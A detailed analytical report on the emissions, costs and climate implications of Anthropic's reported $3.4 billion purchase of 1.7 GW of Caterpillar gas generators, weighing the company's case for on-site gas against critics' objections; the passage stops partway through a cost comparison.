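# Emissions and climate implications of Anthropic's 1.7 GW gas generator purchase

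## The purchase and the machines

Anthropic, the American AI company that develops Claude, agreed in late September 2026 to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of Caterpillar gas-fired generators. The seller was OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, Texas, and the price was about $3.4 billion. The Financial Times first reported the deal on 8 November and called it the largest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI company. The generators are for data centers, where AI companies train and run their models.

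A gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts (MW), measures how fast a machine produces electricity or a customer uses it. The generators' 1.7 GW would cover about 1.2 million American homes, by the conversion in Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's electricity supply. The group also puts the computing capacity Anthropic had under contract in October 2026 at 15 GW, and the generators equal about a ninth of that.

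Natural gas is mostly methane. Burning it produces carbon dioxide, the main cause of global warming, and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. Methane that escapes unburned warms the climate far more, tonne for tonne, than carbon dioxide does. How much of each the generators would release depends on their type, location, annual running hours and exhaust-cleaning equipment, and very little of this information is public.

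### The deal

OnePWR ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years before the sale but then lacked the money to complete the purchase. Its business was to build power plants at customers' sites, own them, and sell the electricity under long contracts. Caterpillar (2026) described this role in March, when the two firms and Vero3, a carbon storage company, announced a joint project that would start with a 500 MW site. Anthropic at first planned to buy power from OnePWR in this way, but it instead took over the orders and the engineering and construction work needed to install the machines. The deal included neither OnePWR as a company nor any of its employees, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, a summary of the Financial Times story for the technology site The Next Web.

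The price works out to $2,000 per kilowatt. That covers hardware and installation, but nobody has published the split or said whether the total includes everything still owed to Caterpillar.

Hong (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, that the generators should become available over the next two years. Some may already exist. OnePWR Solutions (2026) announced in February that it had more than 400 MW of equipment in stock and expected over 800 MW more within 24 months. If Anthropic bought this equipment, roughly a quarter of the 1.7 GW could be installed as soon as a site is ready. OnePWR has not said whether it did, and there is no public explanation for why the February total, a little over 1.2 GW, is about half a gigawatt less than the reported purchase.

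Only part of this account is documented. Piper Sandler, the investment bank that advised OnePWR, published a short notice of the $3.4 billion sale of OnePWR's power generation platform to a "frontier AI lab", meaning a developer of the most advanced models. The notice doesn't mention Anthropic or the capacity, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) pointed out. Those two details, the Caterpillar orders and the history of the negotiation come from the Financial Times, which, according to Stan, relied on one person with knowledge of the deal. Both companies declined to comment to the Financial Times, and neither responded immediately to Bloomberg or Fortune.

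Although only one source identifies the buyer, a mistake seems unlikely because the seller, price and month in the newspaper's account all match the bank's notice, and few companies fit the description "frontier AI lab". The 1.7 GW figure deserves a little more caution because no second source supports it and every emissions estimate scales directly with it.

In an amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November, ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that some of its planned data centers will have on-site gas generation and that it will bear the fuel costs. EconoTimes found nothing in the filing that ties those terms to OnePWR, so the filing does not confirm this purchase.

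Neither company has named a site for the generators. The blogger Reece (2026) guessed Hubbard, Texas, where a data center for Anthropic is under construction, and noted that the generators might still need air permits there. This purchase is separate from the Caterpillar order for the Monarch campus in West Virginia, where Anthropic is renting about 460 MW of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. The campus's developer signed the contract for those generators, which total 2 GW.

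As of early December 2026, no site, air permit or company confirmation appears to be public. The lack of a permit is weak evidence about timing, at least if the machines stay in Texas, because the state can approve permits within weeks. Inside Climate News reported that Misae Gas Power applied on 23 December to install 206 gas generators at a data center outside San Antonio, and that the state granted the permit on 14 January.

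### Engines or turbines

"Gas generator" could describe two kinds of machine. Both burn gas to turn a shaft, which spins a magnetic rotor inside coils of wire to produce an electric current. They differ in how they turn the shaft.

A reciprocating engine works like a car engine but is much larger. Each cylinder takes in a mixture of gas and air, a piston compresses it, a spark ignites it, and the expanding hot gas drives the piston down and turns a crankshaft. The piston then pushes the exhaust out and the cycle repeats. Wheeler Cat's *G3520H Combined Heat and Power (CHP) Solution Gas Generator*, a dealer's product page, describes a Caterpillar model that has 20 cylinders with a combined volume of about 98 litres and produces 2.48 MW continuously. A 1.7 GW fleet would take about 685 of these, or about 550 of Caterpillar's largest fast-starting gas sets, a 3.1 MW unit that Caterpillar (2025)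 introduced for standby use and short-term grid support.

A gas turbine burns its fuel in a continuous flame and has no pistons. A compressor forces air into a combustion chamber, where the fuel burns, and the hot gas spins rows of blades. The blades drive both the generator and the compressor, which takes a large share of the power. The exhaust leaves at several hundred degrees, and a simple-cycle plant releases that heat through its stack. A combined-cycle plant uses it to boil water for a second, steam-driven turbine, which yields perhaps 50% more electricity from the same fuel.

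Caterpillar makes both turbines and engines, and the reports do not settle which kind Anthropic bought. Better Data Center Project quotes the Financial Times as writing "heavy-duty [gas] generators", and Reece quotes Reuters as writing "heavy-duty generators". Both phrases could describe either machine. Tom's Hardware used "turbine" in its headline, *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*, and Reece also wrote of turbines, but both were retelling the Reuters story and neither gave a reason for the word. Grist, an environmental magazine, called the machines engines.

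The indirect evidence favors engines, probably by a good margin. In the March announcement with OnePWR, Caterpillar listed its "natural gas and diesel generation equipment" separately from its gas turbines, which suggests that it normally uses "gas generator" to mean an engine set. Caterpillar's other very large data center orders are for engines. The Monarch campus will use the G3516 gas generator set, according to Heavy Equipment Guide's *Cat to deliver 2 gigawatts of power to AI facility*, and a 4 GW campus in Utah will use the G3520K, according to Reuters' *Caterpillar Inc. Secures Major Contract to Power Utah's Largest Data Center Campus* (2025). The 206 machines near San Antonio average 2.5 MW each, a typical size for a large piston engine, though nothing connects that project to OnePWR's orders. A mixed order is also possible, and a single air permit application would likely show which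 machines were ordered.

The type of machine matters because gas engines and turbines pollute differently. A large gas engine turns about 42% of the fuel's energy into electricity, against roughly 33 to 40% for a simple-cycle turbine of the sizes Caterpillar sells, so the engine emits less carbon dioxide for the same output. Methane slip, the unburned methane in the exhaust, offsets some of that advantage. In an engine, small pockets of gas along the cylinder walls and in the crevices around the piston escape the flame, while a turbine's steady flame burns nearly all the gas. Which machine emits more NOx depends heavily on the exhaust controls the owner installs.

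Regulators also treat the two machines differently. In a permit for a Texas power plant, the state environmental regulator, TCEQ, applied one set of federal standards to combustion turbines and another to reciprocating engines. Texas also lets operators of smaller pollution sources at power plants register within weeks under a permit whose terms the state has already set. The state added a version of this permit for natural gas engines in January 2025, according to a commentary from the American College of Environmental Lawyers.

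Better Data Center Project classes both engines and simple-cycle turbines as inefficient because they emit more per unit of electricity than a modern combined-cycle plant. It estimates that Anthropic's contracted sites will draw about 2.5 GW from on-site gas and that engines and simple-cycle turbines make up 80% of this capacity. Combined-cycle plants use steam turbines, which none of the reports on the OnePWR deal mentions, so a combined-cycle plant seems the least likely type of purchase.

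### From capacity to energy

The 1.7 GW is a capacity, the most that all the machines could produce at one moment. Emissions depend on energy, which is that rate multiplied by time. A year has 8,760 hours, so at full power throughout:

1.7 GW × 8,760 hours = 14,892 gigawatt-hours, or about 14.9 terawatt-hours (TWh)

A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours (MWh), and a megawatt-hour is what a one-megawatt machine produces in an hour at full power. No fleet runs at full power all year, so the generators would produce less than the full 14.9 TWh. Their capacity factor is the electricity they produce in a year divided by what they would produce at full power all year. At a capacity factor of 80% they would produce 11.9 TWh, and at 60% they would produce 8.9 TWh.

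The figures would be much lower if the machines served only as backup. Running them for 100 hours a year would generate 0.17 TWh, about 1% of the maximum. Anthropic has not said whether it intends to use them for backup or main power. OnePWR's business suggests main power, however, since it offered customers their regular supply under long-term contracts, and Caterpillar wrote in March of "around-the-clock power". Global Power Supply, which sells such equipment, makes the same distinction in a paper for prospective buyers, describing a well-designed on-site system as a main power plant rather than a backup generator.

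An emissions estimate also requires the heat rate, the fuel energy a machine burns for each unit of electricity. Heat rate is the inverse of efficiency, so lower is better. American engineers state it in British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. One kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 Btu, so the Caterpillar engine at its maximum efficiency of 42.4% has a heat rate of 3,412 ÷ 0.424, or about 8,050. A simple-cycle turbine at 35% efficiency comes to about 9,750, and a combined-cycle plant at 60% to about 5,700.

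The engine's efficiency figure describes its best performance, and efficiency falls when an engine runs below full load. Manufacturers also usually leave out the heat that the exhaust carries off as water vapor, while American fuel statistics count it. With that heat included, the engine would burn closer to 8,900 Btu per kilowatt-hour. Combining a manufacturer's efficiency figure with a government emission factor without correcting for this difference would understate carbon dioxide emissions by about a tenth.

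On-site generation also affects how hard the machines can run. A data center with on-site generation, also called "behind the meter" generation, makes its power on the premises and uses it there without passing it through the public grid. Grid customers share the reserves of hundreds of power plants, so they do not notice when one plant breaks down. A data center without a grid connection has only its own machines, which need regular servicing and sometimes fail, so the operator installs more capacity than the computers need. The minimum is N+1, which means enough machines to carry the full load plus one spare, and large plants often keep more.

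Small units make spare capacity cheaper. A 100 MW data center needs 41 of the 2.48 MW engines, and four spares add about a tenth to the plant's capacity. If the same site ran on three 35 MW turbines, a single spare would add a third. Batteries can provide part of the backup by carrying the load for the seconds or minutes another engine needs to start. Global Power Supply argues that at small sites, up to about 5 MW, engines with a suitable battery can match the reliability of N+1 without a dedicated standby machine. The Utah campus will have 1.1 gigawatt-hours of storage beside its engines.

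Anthropic's 1.7 GW of generators would therefore probably supply noticeably less than 1.7 GW of data centers. If a fifth of the machines were idle at any given time, the fleet would supply 1.36 GW, and its capacity factor could not exceed 80% even if the computers ran constantly.

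## Anthropic's case for gas

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it bought the generators. Its general reasons for using gas appear in a July 2025 policy report, a February 2026 pledge on electricity prices, an October 2026 infrastructure page, and the registration statement (S-1) for its stock market listing. Speed is the best of these reasons, because a company that already has generators may be able to power a data center well before the local grid can. On-site gas also partly helps Anthropic keep its promise to protect other customers from higher electricity bills. It can spare them the cost of new power lines, but the extra demand for gas can still raise the price of their electricity.

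### The 2025 report

*Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic's set of proposals for the US executive branch, forecast that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. About half of this was for training, the process of developing a model. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, and a handful of American competitors with similar plans would bring the total for training to 20 to 25 GW. It assumed that inference, the everyday use of finished models, would need at least as much.

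A company that wants faster permits has a reason to forecast high. One outside forecast that the report cites, from 2023, projected that AI data centers would need only 14 to 19 GW worldwide in 2028, but the more recent estimates it cites are higher than Anthropic's. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 56 GW in the United States by 2028 for computing equipment alone, without cooling. RAND projected 117 GW worldwide, and the United States accounts for almost half of global data center power use. Demand has since grown quickly enough to make Anthropic's forecast look reasonable. Anthropic alone had 15 GW under contract by October 2026, although much of that capacity does not exist yet. The OnePWR generators would cover a little over 3% of the 50 GW, or about a third of one 5 GW training site.

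In the report, Anthropic argued for urgency mainly by comparing the United States with China, which added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much. Anthropic attributed part of the gap to permits. Chinese regulators typically approve construction in three to six months, while an American project can wait years for federal environmental review and local zoning. Anthropic argued that American delays could cause the country to lose its lead in AI, and with it a military advantage, though it did not want the United States to copy China's system.

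This comparison supports building quickly, but it gives little support to gas in particular. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, as the title of Anthropic's source for the 400 GW figure suggests. A gigawatt of solar panels produces less than a third as much energy in a year as a gigawatt of gas generators running steadily, so the figure overstates China's lead in electricity generated. But China still added a great deal of power quickly while building mostly renewables.

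Anthropic asked for an "all of the above" energy policy. It wanted faster permits for gas, geothermal and nuclear plants, and a government reserve of turbines and other scarce equipment. It also suggested that the Environmental Protection Agency consider letting states exempt projects from New Source Review on national security grounds. New Source Review is the main air pollution permit a large new plant needs before construction.

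An appendix gives target dates for building on federal land:

| Project | Reviews and permits complete | Construction complete |
|---|---|---|
| Training data centers | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Solar plants with storage | June 2026 | January 2028 |
| Transmission lines | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Natural gas plants | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Geothermal plants | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |

Anthropic called these dates notional and assumed that the government would adopt its proposals. On this schedule, the gas plants would open most of a year after the data centers and solar plants. The schedule also leaves out the wait for turbines, which can add years. Anthropic also wrote in the report that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical choices for training sites over the next few years. In July 2025, it wanted gas to be available but did not present it as the fastest or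 cheapest option.

### Speed and reliability

By October 2026 the emphasis had changed. On its infrastructure page, Anthropic describes gas as quick to bring online, able to follow demand, and abundant in the places it is considering. It also mentions plans to broaden its energy mix.

The claim about speed makes more sense for this purchase than for gas plants in general, where it is hard to reconcile with the 2025 appendix. By taking over orders that were already two years old, Anthropic skipped much of the wait for equipment. If the generators are piston engines, as seems likely, they arrive from the factory largely assembled, and the first few dozen can start running while crews install the rest. A plant on private land in Texas would also usually avoid the federal reviews that account for much of the schedule in the appendix. The speed comes mostly from already having the equipment, so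 a company with a warehouse full of solar panels and batteries could make a similar argument.

The alternative is to wait for a grid connection. According to Anthropic, utilities typically take four to six years to approve a connection for a new power plant, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. The first figure is for plants that supply the grid, so it does not directly measure how long a data center would wait to draw power. But a grid that cannot add plants quickly will have trouble serving large new customers. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that none of 12 proposals for dealing with rising demand won approval in the grid region covering Pennsylvania.

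Anthropic told investors much the same in the November amendment to its S-1, where it described access to electricity as a limit on data center expansion in several markets, including the United States, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). It also warned that transformers, turbines, generators and substations can take years to obtain, according to Hong. The warning shows that Anthropic saw equipment as a bottleneck at about the time it bought the generators, but not how likely a delay is, because companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

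Anthropic is also becoming more directly responsible for its power supply. It has mostly rented space in data centers that Amazon, Google and others built, but it now plans to shift toward dedicated sites of its own, Worland (2026) reported for Time in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, noted that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. The generators cost seven times that amount, which is a large step for a company used to renting.

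Delay is expensive enough to explain the generators' price. When demand exceeds its long-term capacity, Anthropic buys short-term computing at higher rates. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites the November filing's figure of $5.0 billion for one quarter of this computing. Two of the agreements, both with SpaceX, would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can give 90 days' notice to end them. The entire generator purchase costs little more than one month of that service. This comparison somewhat overstates the generators' value, since Anthropic would still have to pay for chips and buildings, and a late substation or chip shipment could hold up a site that has power. Even so, the generators could plausibly pay for themselves if they brought a large site into use a few months earlier.

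Reliability is the other part of the argument. When Anthropic announced its 2025 report, it wrote that training needs continuous access to "firm, reliable power sources", meaning power that is available at any hour and in any weather. Gas generators can provide this as long as fuel arrives, and large engines can reach full power within minutes. Epoch AI, an independent research group, writes in its guide *What you need to know about AI data centers* that gas is popular with developers for similar reasons, because it is relatively cheap and available all day, and the plants are fairly quick to build.

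Reliability is a weaker argument for leaving the grid altogether. In 2025 Anthropic listed stability and reliability among the benefits of a grid connection, along with simpler construction and the chance to sell surplus power. It thought a 5 GW site would struggle to generate all its own electricity by 2028. It expected on-site plants to help data centers open at partial capacity before every approval was in place.

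In the strongest version of Anthropic's case, the generators would start a site early, and the grid would take over much of the load when a connection arrived. The generators might then run for only a few hundred hours a year, which would cut their emissions by more than 90%. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, and an operator that has already paid for its generators may prefer to keep running them if gas is cheap. The need for speed justifies using gas only for the first few years of a plant's life. Some of the power terms in the S-1 last 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub, but nothing public connects those terms to these generators.

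### The electricity price pledge

On 11 February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. It said it would pay, through higher monthly electricity charges, for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them. It would work to bring "net-new" generation online to match its data centers' needs, and until that generation was running, it would estimate and cover the effect of its demand on prices. It also said it was investing in systems that reduce its data centers' power use when the grid is under strain.

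Anthropic's promise is narrower than some coverage suggested. Any customer pays for its own electricity, so the new element is paying for the data centers' effect on other customers. E&E News' *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* described the promise as one to pay the full cost of the electricity the data centers use. Anthropic applies the commitments directly to data centers that partners develop for it. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it says only that it is exploring what it can do.

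A data center can raise other people's electricity bills. In many American electricity markets, the operator accepts the cheapest offers from power plants until supply meets demand, and the last offer accepted sets the price they all receive. As a simplified example, suppose a region uses 20 GW and the price is $40 per megawatt-hour. A 1 GW data center connects, a more expensive plant has to run, and the price rises to $42. If everyone buys at the market price, the other customers together pay an extra $40,000 every hour, or about $350 million a year. They may also pay for new lines and substations, because utilities usually spread those costs across all their customers.

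A data center that runs entirely on its own generators avoids both effects, because it adds no demand to the market and needs no new lines. Anthropic also doesn't have to compensate grid customers, which would require estimating what prices would have been without the data center. Experts can disagree widely about that estimate. From the public's point of view, this is probably the best argument for on-site power. The advantage shrinks if the site keeps a grid connection for backup, because the utility must then build and reserve capacity for it.

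Gas generators also count toward the pledge to add new generation, which does not require the new power to be clean. It is less clear whether this purchase adds any generation overall. If Anthropic had not bought the machines, Caterpillar could probably have sold them to someone else, perhaps another data center developer who will now have to use the grid.

The pledge contains no deadline and no method for calculating price effects. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed its approach to grid costs but wanted energy experts to judge whether it would work. Anthropic was under some pressure to offer it. SiliconANGLE noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had made similar commitments and that New York senators had just proposed halting new data center permits. E&E News reported that the White House was drafting a similar agreement for large technology companies.

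### Competition for gas

Generators behind the meter still buy gas in the same market as everyone else. At a capacity factor of 80% and a heat rate of 8,900 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the 1.7 GW fleet would burn about 106 trillion Btu of gas a year. That is roughly 0.3 billion cubic feet a day, or 0.3% of the around 90 billion that the United States consumes, so the fleet on its own would barely change the national price.

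The effect could be much larger if many companies do the same. Better Data Center Project counted 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, about a hundred times Anthropic's purchase. If all of it used similar generators and ran at the same rate as in the estimate above, it would burn almost a third as much gas as the country uses now. Developers will surely abandon many of these projects, and the more efficient plants would burn less, but even a quarter of that total would be a major new source of demand.

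Higher gas prices raise electricity prices because gas plants often set the market price. A typical gas plant might burn 7.5 million Btu to produce a megawatt-hour, so its costs rise by $7.50 per megawatt-hour when gas rises by $1 per million Btu. In the 20 GW region described above, if gas rose by about 27 cents per million Btu, it would cost other customers as much as connecting the data center did. Households that heat with gas would also pay more for heating, and Anthropic's pledge covers only electricity.

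A grid-connected data center would cause much of the same increase, since grid plants would burn gas to supply it. Competition for fuel is therefore not a strong reason to prefer the grid. But because of that competition, Anthropic cannot fully protect other customers by generating its own power from gas, and the February pledge does not clearly require it to compensate them for the increase.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its S-1, though as a risk to its own business. In a passage Hong quoted, the company said that as more operators turn to gas, it expects "increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply" and for pipeline capacity. Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), written for the gas industry, identified pipelines as the company's larger worry.

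The effect on gas prices depends heavily on location because pipelines limit where gas can go. Where they are full, a new buyer can push local prices up sharply even if gas is plentiful elsewhere. In Appalachia, the gas producer EQT quickly filled the available space on its Mountain Valley Pipeline, which opened in 2024, through deals with large utilities, The Information reported. In parts of west Texas, wells have produced more gas than the pipelines can carry away. A data center next to those wells could use gas that producers would otherwise sell for almost nothing or burn off. Anthropic says gas is abundant where it plans to build, which would be a good answer to the worry about prices if the site were somewhere like west Texas, but nobody can check the claim until a site is known.

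Anthropic has a financial reason to limit its gas use because it will bear the fuel costs. For a 1.7 GW fleet, each $1 increase in the gas price per million Btu would add about $106 million a year to those costs. That is small compared with what the company spends on computing, so the incentive is probably modest.

### Outside defenders of on-site gas

The Stan and EconoTimes reports on the deal quote no official or energy analyst defending it. Several people in the industry have defended gas for data centers more generally, and most of them have a financial interest in it.

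Toby Rice, the chief executive of EQT, agreed to supply an off-grid data center project at Homer City, Pennsylvania, whose gas plant could support up to 4.4 GW of computing, according to The Information. Such projects give producers like EQT a market for gas that previously had no outlet. Toby Neugebauer, who is trying to build a very large data center complex in Amarillo, Texas, told an industry audience that only gas or nuclear could supply power on the scale a company like Google needs.

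The Information reported that Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of energy, disagreed with him at the same event. She said that new nuclear plants would take ten years and that companies relying only on gas would run into equipment shortages. She pointed to a mix that included wind, solar and a new type of 100-hour battery. Her objection to gas applies less to Anthropic, which took over existing orders, than to a company trying to place the same order today.

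## The case made by environmental groups and commentators

Environmental groups and climate writers raised four objections to Anthropic's use of gas. They said it would add to global warming, harm people living near the gas-burning equipment, and tie the company to fossil fuel for decades. They also argued that a company known for its caution about AI should be equally careful about the climate. Most of them were writing about Anthropic's energy use as a whole and cited the generators, if at all, as one example. The exception was a campaign group that announced, the day after the Financial Times story, that Anthropic now pollutes more than Elon Musk's data centers. The ranking behind that claim does not measure total pollution, so it does not support the claim.

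### Who objected, and to what

Anthropic faced questions about the climate before it bought the generators. In May, Ketan Joshi, a climate and energy writer who used to work in the wind industry, criticized the company for renting computing capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX at a gas-powered site in Memphis, Tennessee (*Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, 2026). In August, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026) contrasted the two AI companies with ExxonMobil, which has voluntarily published sustainability reports for years.

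Climate Power issued the first direct response to the purchase, a 9 November press release titled *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026). Lori Lodes, the group's president, said families deserved to know what the generators would put into their air, and called on Anthropic to spend its billions on clean power and protecting nearby communities. Climate Power opposes the Trump administration's support for gas and coal, and much of the release ties Anthropic to that policy.

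Two other critics mentioned the generators as part of wider complaints. Joshi (2026) listed the purchase last of six points against Anthropic in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, an 11 November briefing on the whole industry. Yoder (2026) cited the deal as an example of how Anthropic adds to data center emissions. Her Grist article, *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, is dated 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

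Other critics addressed the company's energy use as a whole. In a statement of 16 November, *In response to Anthropic's public stock offering* (Jackson, 2026), Greenpeace USA accused Anthropic of asking ordinary investors to help throw the planet "into the climate furnace" and criticized its plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on very large data centers. In Time on 20 November, Worland wrote that Anthropic is relying on gas to expand but says little about what that means for the climate. Climate groups also joined a protest outside the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Signs there read "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and "Freeze AI", according to *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026), so climate was only one of the protesters' grievances.

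Joshi makes some mistakes about the deal in his briefing, though none changes how much gas the generators would burn. He describes the power supplier OnePWR as a turbine manufacturer and dates the September agreement to November. He also writes that Anthropic promised in 2025 to begin designing gas plants by the end of 2026, but that date came from Anthropic's proposed timetable for building on federal land. He points out that Anthropic paid more than three times what Musk's AI company xAI spent on its Memphis turbines. Anthropic's price includes installation, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much more its machines would pollute.

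Anthropic does not appear to have answered any of these critics in public.

### Harm to the climate

The climate objection is that a large new fleet of gas generators would add to emissions for as long as it runs, while countries are trying to cut them. Joshi put the generators' emissions at about 6 million tonnes a year, and those of all Anthropic's upcoming data center projects at nearly 20 million.

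The best evidence that Anthropic could do better is its record on buying renewable power. Better Data Center Project found that the company's only publicly disclosed commitments to renewable power were in Norway and Canada, although most of the data centers the project could identify were in the United States. It estimated that gas would supply 87% of the power for Anthropic's American sites in 2028, and coal 11%. KIberblick's German commentary *Anthropics KI-Strom kommt 2028 fast nur aus Gas* (2026) concluded that a company needing this much electricity should build its own renewable plants.

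The 98% total is high partly because Better Data Center Project gave Anthropic no credit for wind and solar farms already on the grid, which would run with or without its data centers. That is a reasonable way to count the effect of new demand, but it makes the company's power look dirtier than the average mix on those grids. The estimate probably doesn't include the generators as a separate item, since the group worked from known sites and nobody has linked the generators to one.

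Anthropic is also not unusual in turning to gas. According to Joshi's briefing, a selection of major American data center projects are getting 70% of their power from fossil fuels and another 15% from grids that partly use them. Amazon, once well regarded for buying renewable power, is seeking 64% fossil fuel for its new projects. These figures come from different methods, so they don't give an exact ranking, but they suggest that Anthropic is at the dirtier end of an industry that is mostly moving toward fossil fuels.

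Yoder also compared the biggest American data centers with countries such as Denmark and Bolivia. The Denmark figure comes from a Harvard study of 403 data centers, reported by the Associated Press in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026). Those data centers used 82 TWh of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, and the researchers estimated that producing it released 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The study period ended more than a year before Anthropic bought the generators, so the comparison does not describe Anthropic's purchase. At a capacity factor of 80%, the generators would produce 11.9 TWh a year, about a seventh of what all 403 data centers used.

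Simon Stiell, the United Nations climate chief, has rejected the common defense that the AI industry's products will eventually help cut emissions, for example by speeding up research on batteries. He said on 16 November, when negotiators at the COP31 climate talks launched a voluntary pledge to power data centers with clean energy, that claims about future savings "cannot excuse rising pollution now", Borenstein and McDermott reported. The defense is also weak in this case because any contribution AI makes to climate research would be just as large if it ran on solar power, so the benefit justifies gas only if gas brings it about much sooner.

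### Harm to neighbors

On-site generators release their exhaust next to the data center. Before the purchase, Greenpeace argued in *Tech companies have promised not to pass on the cost for energy* that the industry's promises on electricity bills, including Anthropic's, leave out this harm. It described on-site power as the "back door" that most of the companies intended to use.

A good objection to Anthropic's case for on-site gas is that, if the site is near homes, residents might pay slightly less for electricity than if the data center had used the grid, but breathe dirtier air. The February pledge doesn't compensate them for the dirtier air.

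Lodes's request for information is the hardest part of the criticism to dismiss, because the site and the exhaust controls are still undisclosed. Anthropic could publish the expected emissions and planned controls for each site at almost no cost.

Among published pieces, *A crash course on US air pollution*, which the blogger Andy Masley wrote before the purchase, comes closest to arguing that such criticism is overdone. Masley doesn't expect data centers to become a significant air quality problem for the United States as a whole. When Climate Power launched its ranking in July, it cited a more alarming projection that planned data centers would cause 370 to 595 premature deaths and $5.7 billion to $9.2 billion in health costs a year.

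Those views conflict less than they seem to. Several hundred deaths a year would be a serious harm, but a small share of US deaths from air pollution, which most estimates put in the tens of thousands at least. Masley also accepts that data centers can do damage locally, especially where permit rules are lax, and cites xAI's Memphis site as the clearest case. His argument therefore offers some reassurance about air pollution nationally, but not about what 1.7 GW of generators would do to one town. He does not discuss the climate.

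### Whether Anthropic pollutes more than Musk

Climate Power based its headline on its Data Center Air Pollution Tracker, an online ranking of eight large technology companies. The group introduced the tracker on 23 July in a separate release. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better, and use data from the research firm Cleanview on current and planned sites (Climate Power, 2026).

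The scores give equal weight to two measures, according to Trellis' *This tracker ranks AI data center leaders on emissions*. These are the share of a company's data center projects using or planning to use on-site gas, and the carbon dioxide local grids release per megawatt-hour, on a scale from 200 pounds (cleanest) to 1,000 pounds (dirtiest). On 24 July Amazon led with 68, Anthropic was fifth of eight with 59, and xAI was last with 6. Lodes later said that Anthropic had been "one of the cleaner companies" at the start. That description is generous for fifth place, though Anthropic was only nine points behind Amazon.

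A score of this kind describes how clean a company's projects are on average, not how much they pollute in total. Suppose one company has ten 1 GW data centers, two of them powered by on-site gas, and another has a single 300 MW data center that is also powered by on-site gas. The first company does much better on the gas measure because only a fifth of its projects use gas, but it burns more than six times as much gas on site.

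The word "now" in the headline is also a problem, because the score includes planned data centers, which haven't polluted anything yet. Despite the tracker's name, neither measure covers the pollutants that harm people's lungs, so a generator with good exhaust controls would count the same as one with none.

The result of the comparison between Anthropic and Musk could depend on how rented sites are counted. Anthropic rents capacity at SpaceX's Memphis site, and Climate Power treats xAI and SpaceX as one company. The two releases and Trellis don't explain whether a rented site counts against the owner, the tenant or both. If Memphis counts against Anthropic, then some of the pollution that supposedly makes Anthropic worse than Musk comes from Musk's own turbines. The November release mentions Memphis separately, as something Anthropic is "also connected to", which suggests that the site counts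 only against its owner, but this is a guess from the wording.

Joshi cites an analyst's estimate that the Memphis site handles half of all queries to Anthropic's models. The estimate is based on Anthropic's payments to SpaceX. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic pays higher rates for short-term computing than for its long-term capacity.

The score almost certainly excludes the new generators, because the tracker works from a list of projects and the generators have no known site. Lodes also treated the generators as an addition, saying that Anthropic was already polluting more than Musk's operation and was "reportedly getting even worse" with the purchase. The release's opening sentence confuses the matter by saying that the investment makes Anthropic one of the country's worst polluters.

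It is also hard to see how Anthropic could have fallen so far since July. If each half of the score is a simple percentage, a company with even the dirtiest grids on the scale would need on-site gas at almost nine in ten of its projects to score as low as 6. This formula matches Amazon's score but is at least two points too low for Google's, so it is only approximately right. Better Data Center Project expects on-site gas to supply only about a quarter of the contracted power it could trace to particular sites. xAI's score may have risen because it has planned some sites that use the grid, or Climate Power may have changed its method. The text of the November release includes no score for either company and no tonnage.

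Anthropic may well end up emitting more carbon dioxide than Musk's companies because it has contracted for so much computing. But Climate Power's evidence shows at most that Anthropic's projects now have a worse average rating than xAI's.

### A long commitment to gas

Yoder's title refers to "locking in" fossil fuels. The worry is that buying the generators will change which power source is cheapest for Anthropic later.

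A rough calculation shows how the purchase makes it harder for cleaner sources to compete. The generators cost $2,000 per kilowatt, or about $204 a year when spread over 20 years at 8% interest. At a capacity factor of 80%, each kilowatt produces about 7 MWh a year, so the purchase price adds about $29 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Fuel adds about $36 if gas costs $4 per million Btu. Ignoring maintenance, a cleaner source with the same reliability would have been the better choice before the purchase at any price below $65 per megawatt-hour. After the purchase, the $29 is already spent, so the cleaner source has to cost less than $36. Many solar and battery projects that could have supplied power for less than $65 could not do so for less than $36.

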